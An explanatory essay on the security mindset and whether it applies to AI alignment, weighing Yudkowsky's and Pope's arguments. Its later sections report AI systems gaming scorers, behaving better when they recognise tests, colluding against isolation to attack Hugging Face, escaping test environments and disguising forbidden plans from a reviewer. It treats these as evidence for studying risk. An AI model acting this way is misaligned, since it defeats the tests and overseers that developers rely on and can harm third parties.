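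Yudkowsky takes up this idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He points to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. An ordinary programmer might think a crash is less serious than data theft and wait for proof that an attacker could use the bug to steal something. To the OpenBSD developers, a crash shows that some of the code does not behave as they believed. Even if the crash does little damage, it is strong evidence that they don't understand the system, so they can no longer be sure what else the code might do.

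Few organisations have time to treat every oddity this way, and security professionals do not seem to think every flaw matters equally. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 professionals who strongly identified as having it. The paper distinguishes three parts: noticing anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and judging how much those flaws matter in a larger context. Because the professionals were describing themselves, the interviews can't show whether the mindset makes people better at their jobs. They also mentioned downsides, including tension at work and strain on their mental health.

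### Why chance is a weaker test than a search

Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. There are about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. In Yudkowsky's example, 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program do something its designer didn't intend. That is an enormous number, but it is only one input in 10<sup>2300</sup>. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>, and would almost certainly not have found a bad one.

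A flawless program would pass this test too, and since both programs are almost certain to pass, the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence that the program is free of such flaws. But an attacker who understands the program doesn't have to guess. He can study the code, find where it goes wrong and construct an input that triggers the flaw. He may fail, but his chance of success barely depends on how rare the bad inputs are.

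A commenter on the Princeton post describes a more realistic case. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of characters. If the same string occurred inside the attachment, the program reading the file would stop too early. The commenter puts the chance of an accidental match at 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>, so programmers reasonably ignore it. But a program might produce the string from the time of day, a counter and the computer's identification number. Someone who knew these could predict the string and put it in the attachment, which might raise the chance of a match to 1 in 100 or more.

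Adversarial pressure is a search, by a person or a process, for the rare conditions in which a system fails. Yudkowsky's dialogue stresses that the search is what matters, and that it need not involve a human enemy. Bacteria put an antibiotic under this pressure when they evolve resistance, though they intend nothing. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with AI systems that might search in this way. How hard or cleverly anyone searches doesn't matter if the system has no way of failing.

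Random testing is still useful against more common flaws. If one input in a trillion triggered a flaw, testing a billion random inputs a second would trigger it about every seventeen minutes. Another commenter on the Princeton post similarly says that over a few billion events chance is "more devious than any human adversary". He plans for accidents as if they were deliberate attacks, and denies that the security mindset is anything more than good engineering.

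### Ordinary paranoia and the password file

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The harder one is looking for mistakes in one's own reasoning about why the system is safe, and redesigning the system so that it depends on fewer assumptions. Other writers usually use "security mindset" for both skills.

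His main example is a computer that checks its users' passwords. The simplest design stores the passwords in a file, but anyone who reads the file can then log in as any user. The designer could respond in several ways.

| Defence | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Hide the file in a specially protected part of the disk | No attacker can read the file |
| Encrypt the file | No attacker can get both the file and the key that decrypts it |
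| Hide the key too, or encrypt it with further hidden keys | An attacker who finds some of the hidden items won't find the rest |
| Store only a one-way hash of each password | No attacker can work out a password from its hash |

Hiding the password file is ordinary paranoia. The special code that protects the file may contain a bug, particularly if the computer seldom uses that code, and an attacker may find a way to read the disk without going through it. If the file is encrypted, the computer still has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal the key as well.

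More keys help less than they seem to, for the same reason that three experts repeating the same report provide little more evidence than one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of reading any hidden item. If these chances were independent, his chance of reading the file and all seven keys would be one in a hundred million. But suppose half of that 10% comes from a single possible bug that would expose the whole disk. Then he has at least a 5% chance of getting everything, however many keys there are. Going from one key to seven lowers his chance only from about 5.3% to 5.0%, and the extra code may introduce new bugs.

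A one-way hash is a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. When a user chooses a password, the computer stores only its hash. When she logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and checks whether the hashes match. It never has to recover her password, so it needs no decryption key. The designer no longer has to assume that the password file will stay secret, because an attacker who reads it still doesn't have a password he can type in.

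The system still assumes that the hash is hard to reverse, that users choose passwords that are hard to guess, and that nobody can read a password from the computer's memory just after the user types it. Yudkowsky would also stop people from reading the file, in case the hash has a secret weakness. He accepts extra precautions but objects to relying on many weak ones. His example is an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in a row, thinking they can't all be breakable, and produces something an intern at the National Security Agency would crack in an afternoon.

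### Safety stories

Yudkowsky describes a system's security as resting on a safety story, a chain of factual assumptions that together imply the system is safe. All of the assumptions have to hold, as with the four premises of the argument for AI risk, so removing one makes the story stronger. But a story with fewer assumptions can be weaker if those assumptions are less likely to be true. Two independent assumptions that are each 99% likely to be true have a 98% chance of both being true, which is better than relying on one that is 90% likely.

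He advises designers to write the story down and ask whether they really believe each assumption. The assumptions should be neutral facts that don't mention what the designer wants to happen. "Nobody can guess the password" is no good, because it is only a claim that the attacker will fail. "The password is too hard to guess" and "the password has enough entropy" (a measure of unpredictability) have the same problem, because what counts as "too hard" or "enough" depends on what the designer wants.

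Yudkowsky would accept, for example, the pair of statements that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one chosen at random from 2<sup>50</sup> (about 1.1 quadrillion) possibilities, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding it.

The designer can then ask why she believes the attacker is limited to a trillion guesses. Yudkowsky suggests three further assumptions: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow at most about 780 billion guesses, so the limit holds if all three are true. Someone who doubts the story can now say which assumption they doubt; they may think, for example, that a determined attacker would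 continue for a year.

Writing the facts down also exposes a gap in this example. All three limits apply only to guesses the attacker makes by trying to log in. If he has copied the file of hashes, he can test guesses on his own computers without those limits. At ten billion guesses a second, he could try every possible password in about 31 hours. With these numbers, the story once again depends on nobody reading the file, an assumption the hash was supposed to remove. The designer could fix this with longer passwords or a deliberately slow hash, but first she has to notice where the trillion came from.

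Yudkowsky calls the exercise "screwy" advice that probably won't work, and says he is only guessing that it might train the deeper skill.

### Can people learn it?

Schneier suspects that the security mindset is much harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking, so he was curious about an undergraduate course that Tadayoshi Kohno was teaching at the University of Washington. Kohno's students wrote public security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights, pill boxes and safe deposit boxes, and the story about the car dealership came from one of these reviews. Other teachers have borrowed the idea. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, an assignment for a computing course, has students read Schneier and share their own observations with the class.

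Another exercise asks students to cheat. Boing Boing's *Students assigned to cheat on exam use doctored Little Brother cover* (2012) describes an exam set by Greg Conti of West Point and James Caroland of the US Navy, in which students had to write down the first 100 digits of pi with only a day to prepare. None of the 20 students was caught. One had memorised the first ten digits and filled in the rest at random. The exercise spread to other universities. In Temple University's version, *Pi Quiz due in class on Tuesday, September 4th*, students choose how to cheat but fail if the instructor catches them.

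Bowden, Chothia and colleagues evaluated a version at the University of Birmingham in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (2024). They asked for 60 digits, gave students two weeks to prepare and wrote exam rules with deliberate loopholes. One rule said students must stay in their seats "once seated", so anyone who never sat down could walk around the room. One group flew a drone past the window with the answer hanging from it, and one student baked the digits into a pie as coded shapes. All 86 students passed. Of the 64 who described their method, three-quarters had used a loophole and so had not broken the rules.

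These results are weak evidence about whether the exercise teaches anyone to think differently. The invigilators were lenient, and some students copied from others during the exam. In a survey afterwards, most students said the purpose was clear and that they had enjoyed the exercise. The survey did not measure whether they became better at security than students who had not taken part, and Bowden and colleagues say they would like a more exact measure next time. The exercise also trains people to find holes in someone else's rules, which Yudkowsky recommends, but only as training for ordinary paranoia.

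Assignments that make students defend a system as well as attack one may come closer to teaching the deeper skill. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (Cappos and Weiss) describes a series of such assignments that needs very little background knowledge. A later paper, *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos), examines the quality of the attack and defence code that a class of 75 wrote, which is a more relevant measure than enjoyment.

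In at least one classroom experiment, students wrote more secure code when they had relevant examples to follow, and also when they worked in pairs, but a testing tool on its own made no significant difference. This suggests that teaching helps people with a particular task, but it doesn't show that they would question the assumptions behind an unfamiliar system.

### Is the deeper skill rare?

Yudkowsky thinks that many people may be unable to learn the deeper skill, and that people who invent deep defences are even rarer than those who can learn it. He argues that the internet would be much more secure if a few maxims could teach the skill. He compares someone explaining it to a mathematician explaining why one route to a proof looks more promising than another, since a listener can understand the whole explanation without becoming a mathematician.

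The state of the internet is weak evidence that the skill is rare, because we would expect insecure software even if the skill were common. Companies often care more about new features and deadlines than security, and programmers rarely get promoted for preventing an attack that never happens. One reader of the dialogue, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, described an attack on a former employer that succeeded because an engineer had used the standard command for displaying text on a page instead of the company's safe version. Anyone could have found the mistake by searching the code for that command. The reader thought most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia, and that more of it would prevent many attacks.

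He also suspected that the deeper skill and ordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. The exam scores in his course formed a single hump, and he would have expected two if people either had the ability or lacked it. This is not much evidence either, because the exam may have tested mainly what Yudkowsky counts as the easier half, and a talent that one person in a hundred has would not produce a visible second hump in one class.

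Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) found that computer science undergraduates with little or no security training showed core aspects of a security mindset, including awareness of threats and some secure design practices. That counts against the idea that hardly anyone thinks this way without being taught, but noticing threats is again closer to ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky's claim is about how many people can find and remove a hidden assumption in a system they haven't seen before, and nobody seems to have tested that.

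Yudkowsky anticipates doubt about whether the difference is one of kind. One of his characters says that hashing the passwords just seems cleverer than hiding the keys. The other replies that real categories are often fuzzy, but that the distinction remains whether one calls it a difference of kind or of degree. That is reasonable for defences, because a design that is safe even if someone reads the file differs from one that fails in that case, and we can see this without deciding whether their inventors had different kinds of minds. His claim about talent needs separate evidence, and he offers mostly his own experience and Schneier's guess.

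Even if the talent is rare, people without it can use what it produces. Thousands of programmers who could never have invented the one-way hash use it every day. Yudkowsky asks ordinary programmers only to learn the existing deep ideas, have a professional check their reasoning, and listen to the professional's advice. This assumes that they can recognise a professional who has the deeper skill, which may be difficult for someone who lacks it.

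## Does reasoning from computer security carry over to AI alignment?

A security engineer can assume that someone will attack the system. But training can give an AI system the wrong goal without an attacker, so it isn't obvious that the engineer's habits of thought help with alignment. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital (an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed), argues that they do. It accepts that the two problems differ, because an AI system should not be an adversary at all if its developers succeed at alignment. But it says developers still need to examine their designs as an attacker would, since a capable system may find a way to achieve its objective that they never considered.

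### A search without an enemy

Arbital's main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Marcus Hutter, who devised it, gave AIXI the goal of maximising a number that arrives through a reward channel. He imagined that its creators would control the channel and use it to train AIXI. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel and making sure nobody could ever take it back. This behaviour would follow from AIXI's formula, without any malfunction or ill will towards its creators.

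People can miss such solutions because they stop looking once they find one they like. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it observes would do science and create art. But according to Arbital, the AI would score far higher by building devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, then compress to almost nothing.

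Suppose a developer's rule for scoring plans is wrong about one plan in a million, and gives those bad plans its highest scores. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never pick a bad one. A system that compares ten million random plans and picks the highest-scoring one has a 99.995% chance of picking a bad one. A more thorough search makes a bad plan more likely to be picked, even though nobody in the example is hostile.

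Nate Soares likewise compares alignment with security because both kinds of system have to withstand "intelligent searches for loopholes". If a program has a dozen flaws, none serious by itself, an attacker can combine two or more of them in 4,083 ways and needs only one combination that works. Arbital compares this with building a bridge, where the engineer has to find one design that stays up. A security designer has to find one that defeats every attack an opponent could think of, and a design that has survived every attack so far could still fail against the next.

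The essay *Security Mindset*, subtitled "Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures", draws on its author's experience of attacking and defending computer systems for a living since 2000. The author tested one organisation every year and reported the same vulnerability each time, because its developers kept writing filters to block the previous attack instead of correcting the way their pages displayed users' input. The author later looked for ways to make whole classes of mistake impossible, and found practical ones for only about 80% of vulnerabilities in web applications. The essay argues that if people can't yet secure ordinary software, they should expect alignment to be much harder.

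The author also found that the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security work. This finding probably applies to AI companies whether or not the rest of the analogy holds, because it is about people. The essay's claim that a system will have any failure its designers didn't plan against is more doubtful. It is nearly true of software under attack, because attackers look for whatever the designers left out. But training data also gives AI models many useful habits that nobody designed.

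### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argued in detail against the analogy in 2023. He sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will succeed, because machine learning behaves unlike security or any other established field. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, and can join parts of two different models without retraining either. They can also work out which changes to a model's internal numbers gave it a skill, then add those changes to another copy or subtract them. Similar changes would break a cryptographic system. Machine learning also differs from rocketry, because doubling a model's size usually works fine, but doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make it explode.

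One reader replied that the changes in Pope's examples aren't random, and that randomly altering a neural network damages it too. The examples also show only that a model's average performance survives such changes, while safety may depend on what it does in rare situations, which an average can hide. They are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a new training method will break, but weaker evidence that a model which works well is also safe.

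He also rejects the picture of AI that examples like AIXI suggest, because he thinks training a network to do well on some measure almost never makes the network want to maximise that measure. Water reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill, but it doesn't dig lakebeds deeper to reduce it further. Similarly, a language model predicts text because training shaped it to, but it doesn't try to make the world's text easier to predict.

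Pope's most important objection is that the training process is not an adversary. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score. Gradient descent doesn't plan or look for ways around the developers' precautions. He illustrates the difference with two methods that both work 99% of the time.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of new kinds of attack. An attacker who tries 500 kinds has a 99.3% chance that at least one gets through. He will then reuse that one and share it with others, so the filter soon stops almost none of the attacks people actually make. Now suppose that a training method gives an AI system good values 99% of the time. Using it once doesn't make it less likely to work the next time, because nothing has learned how to defeat it. If developers used it to train 50 systems, there would be about a 40% chance that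 at least one turned out badly, but the chance for each system would still be 1%. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution.

The contrast is correct but incomplete, because the method has to stay 99% reliable as AI systems become more capable, and developers have to know that it does. They might measure its reliability on today's models and then use it on one with abilities that create new ways to fail. The 99% figure would then be out of date, even though gradient descent is not an adversary.

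Pope accepts that adversaries appear once people start using a model. Some users write prompts designed to make it break its rules, a practice known as jailbreaking. But the pressure comes from those users, since the model doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. He also thinks a system can have good values even if someone could corrupt it. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He would instead judge the values of people and AI systems by whether they move towards or away from situations that would break those values.

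As evidence, he gave GPT-4 a scenario in which it could protect itself from manipulation. Excluding answers in which it said it couldn't control the cameras, GPT-4 switched them off about half the time, and it almost always said it would alert hospital staff or security. This shows that the model could describe a sensible response, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task, when breaking a rule might help it succeed.

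Pope thinks raising children is a better comparison than computer security, because it is the one case where we have seen a powerful general intelligence acquire values. A parenting book that taught people to guarantee their child's exact goals would be absurd. He believes that children form values by principles similar to those of machine learning. If he is right, the comparison gives some reason for hope, since most children turn out reasonably well without any guarantee. However, parents start with a child who already has human instincts. Society is also usually strong enough to limit the damage when a child turns out badly, but it may not be strong enough to limit the damage from a superintelligent AI.

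The two sides also disagree about what makes someone an expert. Arbital suggests judging people who claim expertise in AI safety by the flaws they have found in other people's proposals. Pope replies that this works in security because everyone can see whether an attack succeeded, whereas alignment has no such clear signal. Arbital partly addresses this by asking for flaws they can demonstrate decisively, preferably in mathematics. But finding a flaw in a formula like AIXI doesn't prove that someone can predict how a trained neural network will behave. As a counterexample, Pope cites Yudkowsky's assumption that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, after less than a day's work.

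### Does learning create its own pressure?

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to answer the objection that training has no adversary. It concedes that talk of "weird selection forces" leaves many readers unconvinced, and that modern AI systems don't consist of one part that proposes plans and another that grades them. Its own argument starts from the observation that nobody can break a true assumption. If the assumptions in a safety story are all true and together sufficient, the system is safe however clever it is. If one is false, a better learner is more likely to discover this or something that follows from it. The developers would then prefer a weaker learner, and the essay counts any such situation as adversarial.

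The essay supports this with an experiment on insects by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected populations that had few adults. Selection has no hostile intent, but it favoured any trait that kept the number of adults low, not just the reduced egg-laying one might expect. Some populations did become less fertile, but others took longer to mature, and some ate more of their own eggs and larvae.

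In an AI example from a shorter version of the argument, developers remove everything about a dangerous topic from the training data and assume that the model can't learn about it. But a model that learns well enough might use the remaining data to work out what was removed.

One commenter objected that a nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can cause a disaster without understanding anything, while an intelligent system might know that an assumption is false and do nothing about it. This points to a problem with the essay's definition. Someone whose car has faulty brakes would prefer a weaker engine, but the engine isn't searching for the fault. Wanting a system to be less powerful shows only that its power makes a mistake more harmful. The comparison with security holds only if something also steers the system towards the mistake.

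In another of the essay's examples, developers train an AI programmer by rewarding good performance and penalising any security holes they find in its code. If the code has a hole they can't see, they reward it fully. Training will therefore favour hidden holes over visible ones, and if code with hidden holes is also quicker to write, training may favour it over sound code too. A difference between what the developers want and what they can check is enough to cause this, even if the training process has no intentions.

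Pope thinks the real task is to build AI that doesn't exploit gaps in its instructions, and that researchers have made enormous progress on it. Large models already trained on a great deal of text are better at inferring what people mean from limited guidance. A critic replied that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that the developers' choice of score and data determines which one it finds. The critic agreed that the search itself isn't hostile, but thought that most choices of score and data wouldn't produce an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when choosing them.

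Pope concedes that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back", and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he doesn't think the possibility of such an AI makes today's alignment research adversarial, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the research. The disagreement is therefore about whether the pressure on a safety story begins during training or only after training has failed. A search could put pressure on a safety story in several places.

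| When the search happens | What is searching | For what | Does it require a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Gradient descent | Anything that raises the score | No |
| When developers choose a method or model | The developers, or software working for them | Anything that passes the tests | No |
| When people use the system | Users trying to misuse it | Prompts that break its rules | No |
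| When the system carries out a task | The AI system itself | Ways around its limits | Yes, to some degree |

Pope accepts that hostile users and misaligned systems are dangerous. The dispute is about whether the search involved in training and in choosing methods tends to find dangerous mistakes. It will mostly find good behaviour if that is usually the easiest way to score well, but it will find cheating if cheating often scores better and developers can't see it. We need experiments to find out which is more common, because defining "adversarial" differently can't settle it.

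### Models that notice tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for instance by withholding information that a user needed. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore appear mainly when models think they are being tested.

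The result bears on the assumption that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 20% of tests if it never recognised that it was being tested. Its chance of passing 50 independent tests would be about 1 in 70,000, so a perfect record would be very strong evidence of safety. If the model instead recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of tests and has a 36% chance of passing all 50. A perfect record would then raise an initial 50% probability that the model is safe to only about 73%, assuming that a safe model always passes.

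This fits the argument that learning can exploit false assumptions, since a model can learn what tests look like without being hostile. But the result doesn't show whether training produced a hidden goal. A model might behave better in tests because they cue it to follow its rules. The study also doesn't show how large the difference would be in ordinary use, where researchers have less control over what a model believes about its situation.

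### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

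Each agent in the test, ExploitGym, was supposed to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

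Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it appeared to be the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

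These findings strongly support Arbital's premise that a capable system searching for success can undermine the argument that it is safe without being hostile to anyone. The scoring treated a correct answer as proof that an agent had done the task as instructed, but within hours the agents had found a general way to get correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they spent days looking for ways around a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

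The incident also counts against Pope's hope that AI systems will steer away from situations that would break their values. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. Their behaviour doesn't fit AIXI very well either. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do.

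A low failure rate is also less reassuring when agents cooperate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, working alone, had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a serious weakness in a company's defences. The chance that at least one would find it is about 70%, and that agent could then tell the rest. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents began attacking after one discovered a weakness and another confirmed it. The agents did to the company's defences what Pope says attackers do to a filter.

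But Pope never denied that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. To settle the dispute with him, we would need to know how training produced this behaviour, which the investigation did not cover. OpenAI has said agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If agents that did so scored better, training would have rewarded the habit, which is the kind of pressure Pope's critics describe. If it made no difference to their scores, something else must explain it. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

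The setting was also unusual. The test required hacking and gave many agents an impossible task, some of them with several days to work on it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards against hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is very different from planning to take control from people.

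There have been other incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. We can't tell from this count how often agents misbehave, since we don't know how many tasks they completed without trouble. The count also doesn't show that AI systems still disobey after repeated training to stop, the observation on the teacher's list that would raise her credence from 5% to 9.5%.

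### Automated researchers and known failures

The most encouraging recent evidence for Pope's side comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents worked mostly on small, publicly available models. They tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip and aimed to improve results on three to five tests for each kind of misbehaviour.

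The agents reduced all ten failures without significantly reducing general ability. Their top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. After about six hours on average, the agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them.

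This supports Pope's premise that training doesn't adapt to defeat a good method. The improvements mostly persisted on the unseen test and in the simulated conversations, but they should have disappeared if every fix had merely moved the problem somewhere the tests didn't cover. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, with about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

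In two comparison runs, the full system reduced sycophancy but closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also found that improving a model on just one test produced no general improvement, as we would expect if a search exploits the peculiarities of whatever it maximises.

Chen and colleagues took precautions that a security engineer would recognise. They hid one test from the agents, used the operating system to block access to the test's data, and had a separate AI model inspect the agents' code before each run. They still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. The researchers reported no winning method that came from cheating, but they say their agents weren't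 trying hard to avoid detection.

Hidden tests are valuable because choosing the best of many methods is itself a search, which can turn up methods that pass a test without working. Suppose agents try 100 methods, of which five work and always pass a test, while each of the other 95 has a 10% chance of passing. About 14.5 methods will pass, and two-thirds of those won't work. A second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce that share to about 16%. But if both tests have the same blind spot, the second may remove hardly any of the methods that don't work. In the trial on Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably more aware of being tested, a sensible precaution against this kind of blind spot.

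The study partly supports both sides. It shows that ordinary methods can make real progress on failures that researchers know how to measure, and that the search for those methods needs some protection against cheating. It does not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, such as the long assignments companies now give to AI agents. Chen and colleagues also point out that their approach depends on having a test for each failure. If the most dangerous failure of a future system is one nobody has thought to test for, an automated researcher will have no score to improve.

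## Does a flaw in a safety plan show that catastrophe is likely?

Critics of AI safety plans often point to an unproven assumption, such as that a company's tests would catch a model that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring. Suppose the teacher reads that a respected researcher has found such a gap in a leading company's plan. The company should probably fix it, but the discovery may hardly change how likely a catastrophe is.

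### Designing and forecasting

An engineer who designs a bridge to survive a once-in-a-century flood thinks the flood has about a 1% chance of happening this year. She strengthens the bridge anyway because a collapse would cost far more than the extra steel. Designers with a security mindset similarly treat every unproven assumption as if it may fail, and try to build a system that stays safe if it does. This is a standard for design, though, and a forecaster still has to estimate how often such assumptions fail and how often the failure leads to disaster.

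Suppose a safety plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. A careful designer would worry about all five. A forecaster would calculate a 77% chance that they all hold and a 23% chance that at least one is false. If a false assumption leads to catastrophe one time in ten, because people usually notice the problem or something else prevents the harm, the chance of catastrophe is about 2.3%. Someone who concluded from the five unproven assumptions that catastrophe was certain would overestimate the risk more than fortyfold.

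It is easy to conclude from a flaw in a safety plan that catastrophe is likely, because "the plan isn't safe" can mean either that nobody has shown it to be safe or that it will probably fail. Developers can make the opposite mistake and decide that a plan needs no backup because it will probably work, though a bridge with a 2.3% chance of collapse would be unacceptable.

In ordinary software, the design standard is sometimes also a reasonable forecast. When Firefox crashes in a way that suggests it has corrupted its own memory, its developers presume that an attacker could exploit the bug. This is reasonable because security researchers have turned many similar bugs into working attacks. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems more capable than people. A critic can therefore reasonably tell a developer that it is too early to be 99.999% sure of a plan, but needs separate evidence to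 claim that the plan will fail in a particular way.

### The evidence in a flaw

Suppose the teacher thinks a safety plan has a 50% chance of working, and its critics are thorough enough to find some flaw in 95% of workable plans and 99% of unworkable ones. When they report a flaw, the chance that the plan is unworkable rises from 50% to only about 51%, because they would probably have found one whether or not the plan was workable.

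She would learn more if they searched just as hard and found no flaws. That happens with 5% of workable plans and 1% of unworkable ones, so the chance that the plan works would rise to about 83%. The search must be serious, because critics who skim will find no flaws in most plans, workable or not.

She can also learn a lot from a failed test. If 20% of workable plans and 80% of unworkable ones fail a test, then a failure raises the chance that a plan is unworkable from 50% to 80%. But that 80% is not the probability of a catastrophe, because the developers might replace the plan or the AI might turn out to be harmless without it. If one in five unworkable plans led to catastrophe, the risk from the plan that failed the test would be 16%.

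It is often unclear what a failure in alignment research means. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope points out that people in computer security can easily check whether someone has broken a system and have established ways to judge how much the break matters, while alignment researchers mostly have neither. His example is "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a search process such as gradient descent to keep themselves going. One researcher built an artificial case in which such a pattern formed. About two and a half years later, another made the case slightly more realistic by raising the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000. The results were very different and weakly suggested that demons are less likely to form in larger systems. Real AI models are vastly larger than either version, and researchers still disagreed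 about what the two results meant.

A failure in a toy model therefore deserves less weight than one in a realistic test. If 80% of unworkable plans and 60% of workable ones would fail in the toy model, a failure there raises the chance that a plan is unworkable from 50% to only 57%.

One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a blog post that revisits Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, said that few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems lack known catastrophic flaws. If this means only that someone has described how each proposal could fail, it is weak evidence that catastrophe is likely, because we would expect the same even if several of them would work. More worryingly, the commenter claimed that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend on its models being unable to hide it, and that the company's own reports give less assurance with each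 new model. If that is right, it should count for more than another imagined failure, because we would not expect assurance to fall if the methods were keeping up with the models.

Successes can be hard to interpret too. According to the post, the methods used on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle each step from one model to the next. Another commenter replied that this could go well until a model has different aims and enough ability to pursue them safely. We would expect the successes so far under either view, so they don't show which is right.

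### Why banks tolerate fraud

Some systems work for decades with flaws that everyone knows about. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, wrote that identity thieves probably have most people's card details, yet hardly anyone seems to know a person who has lost more than $1,000, and banks can repay what thieves take. Companies spend much less on preventing fraud than security experts would like. They would go out of business if their losses rose a hundredfold, but they think this is unlikely.

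The reader concluded that treating every vulnerability as dangerous makes sense for someone designing software, but not for a large organisation deciding how much to spend on security. If known vulnerabilities reliably led to disaster, the world's financial system would have collapsed by now. The reader deliberately limited this objection to ordinary computer security and did not apply it to advanced AI.

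One reply was that anyone who notices many small holes should allow that they might grow unexpectedly. A better reply is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a bank can repay stolen money. Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue, makes a similar distinction when a friend asks her about a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods. She wants to know whether the company could reimburse its customers if it lost everything the drones were carrying that day, and whether daily checks against paper receipts would reveal a problem in time. She accepts that it is often better to fix bugs as they appear when the software can't destroy anything important.

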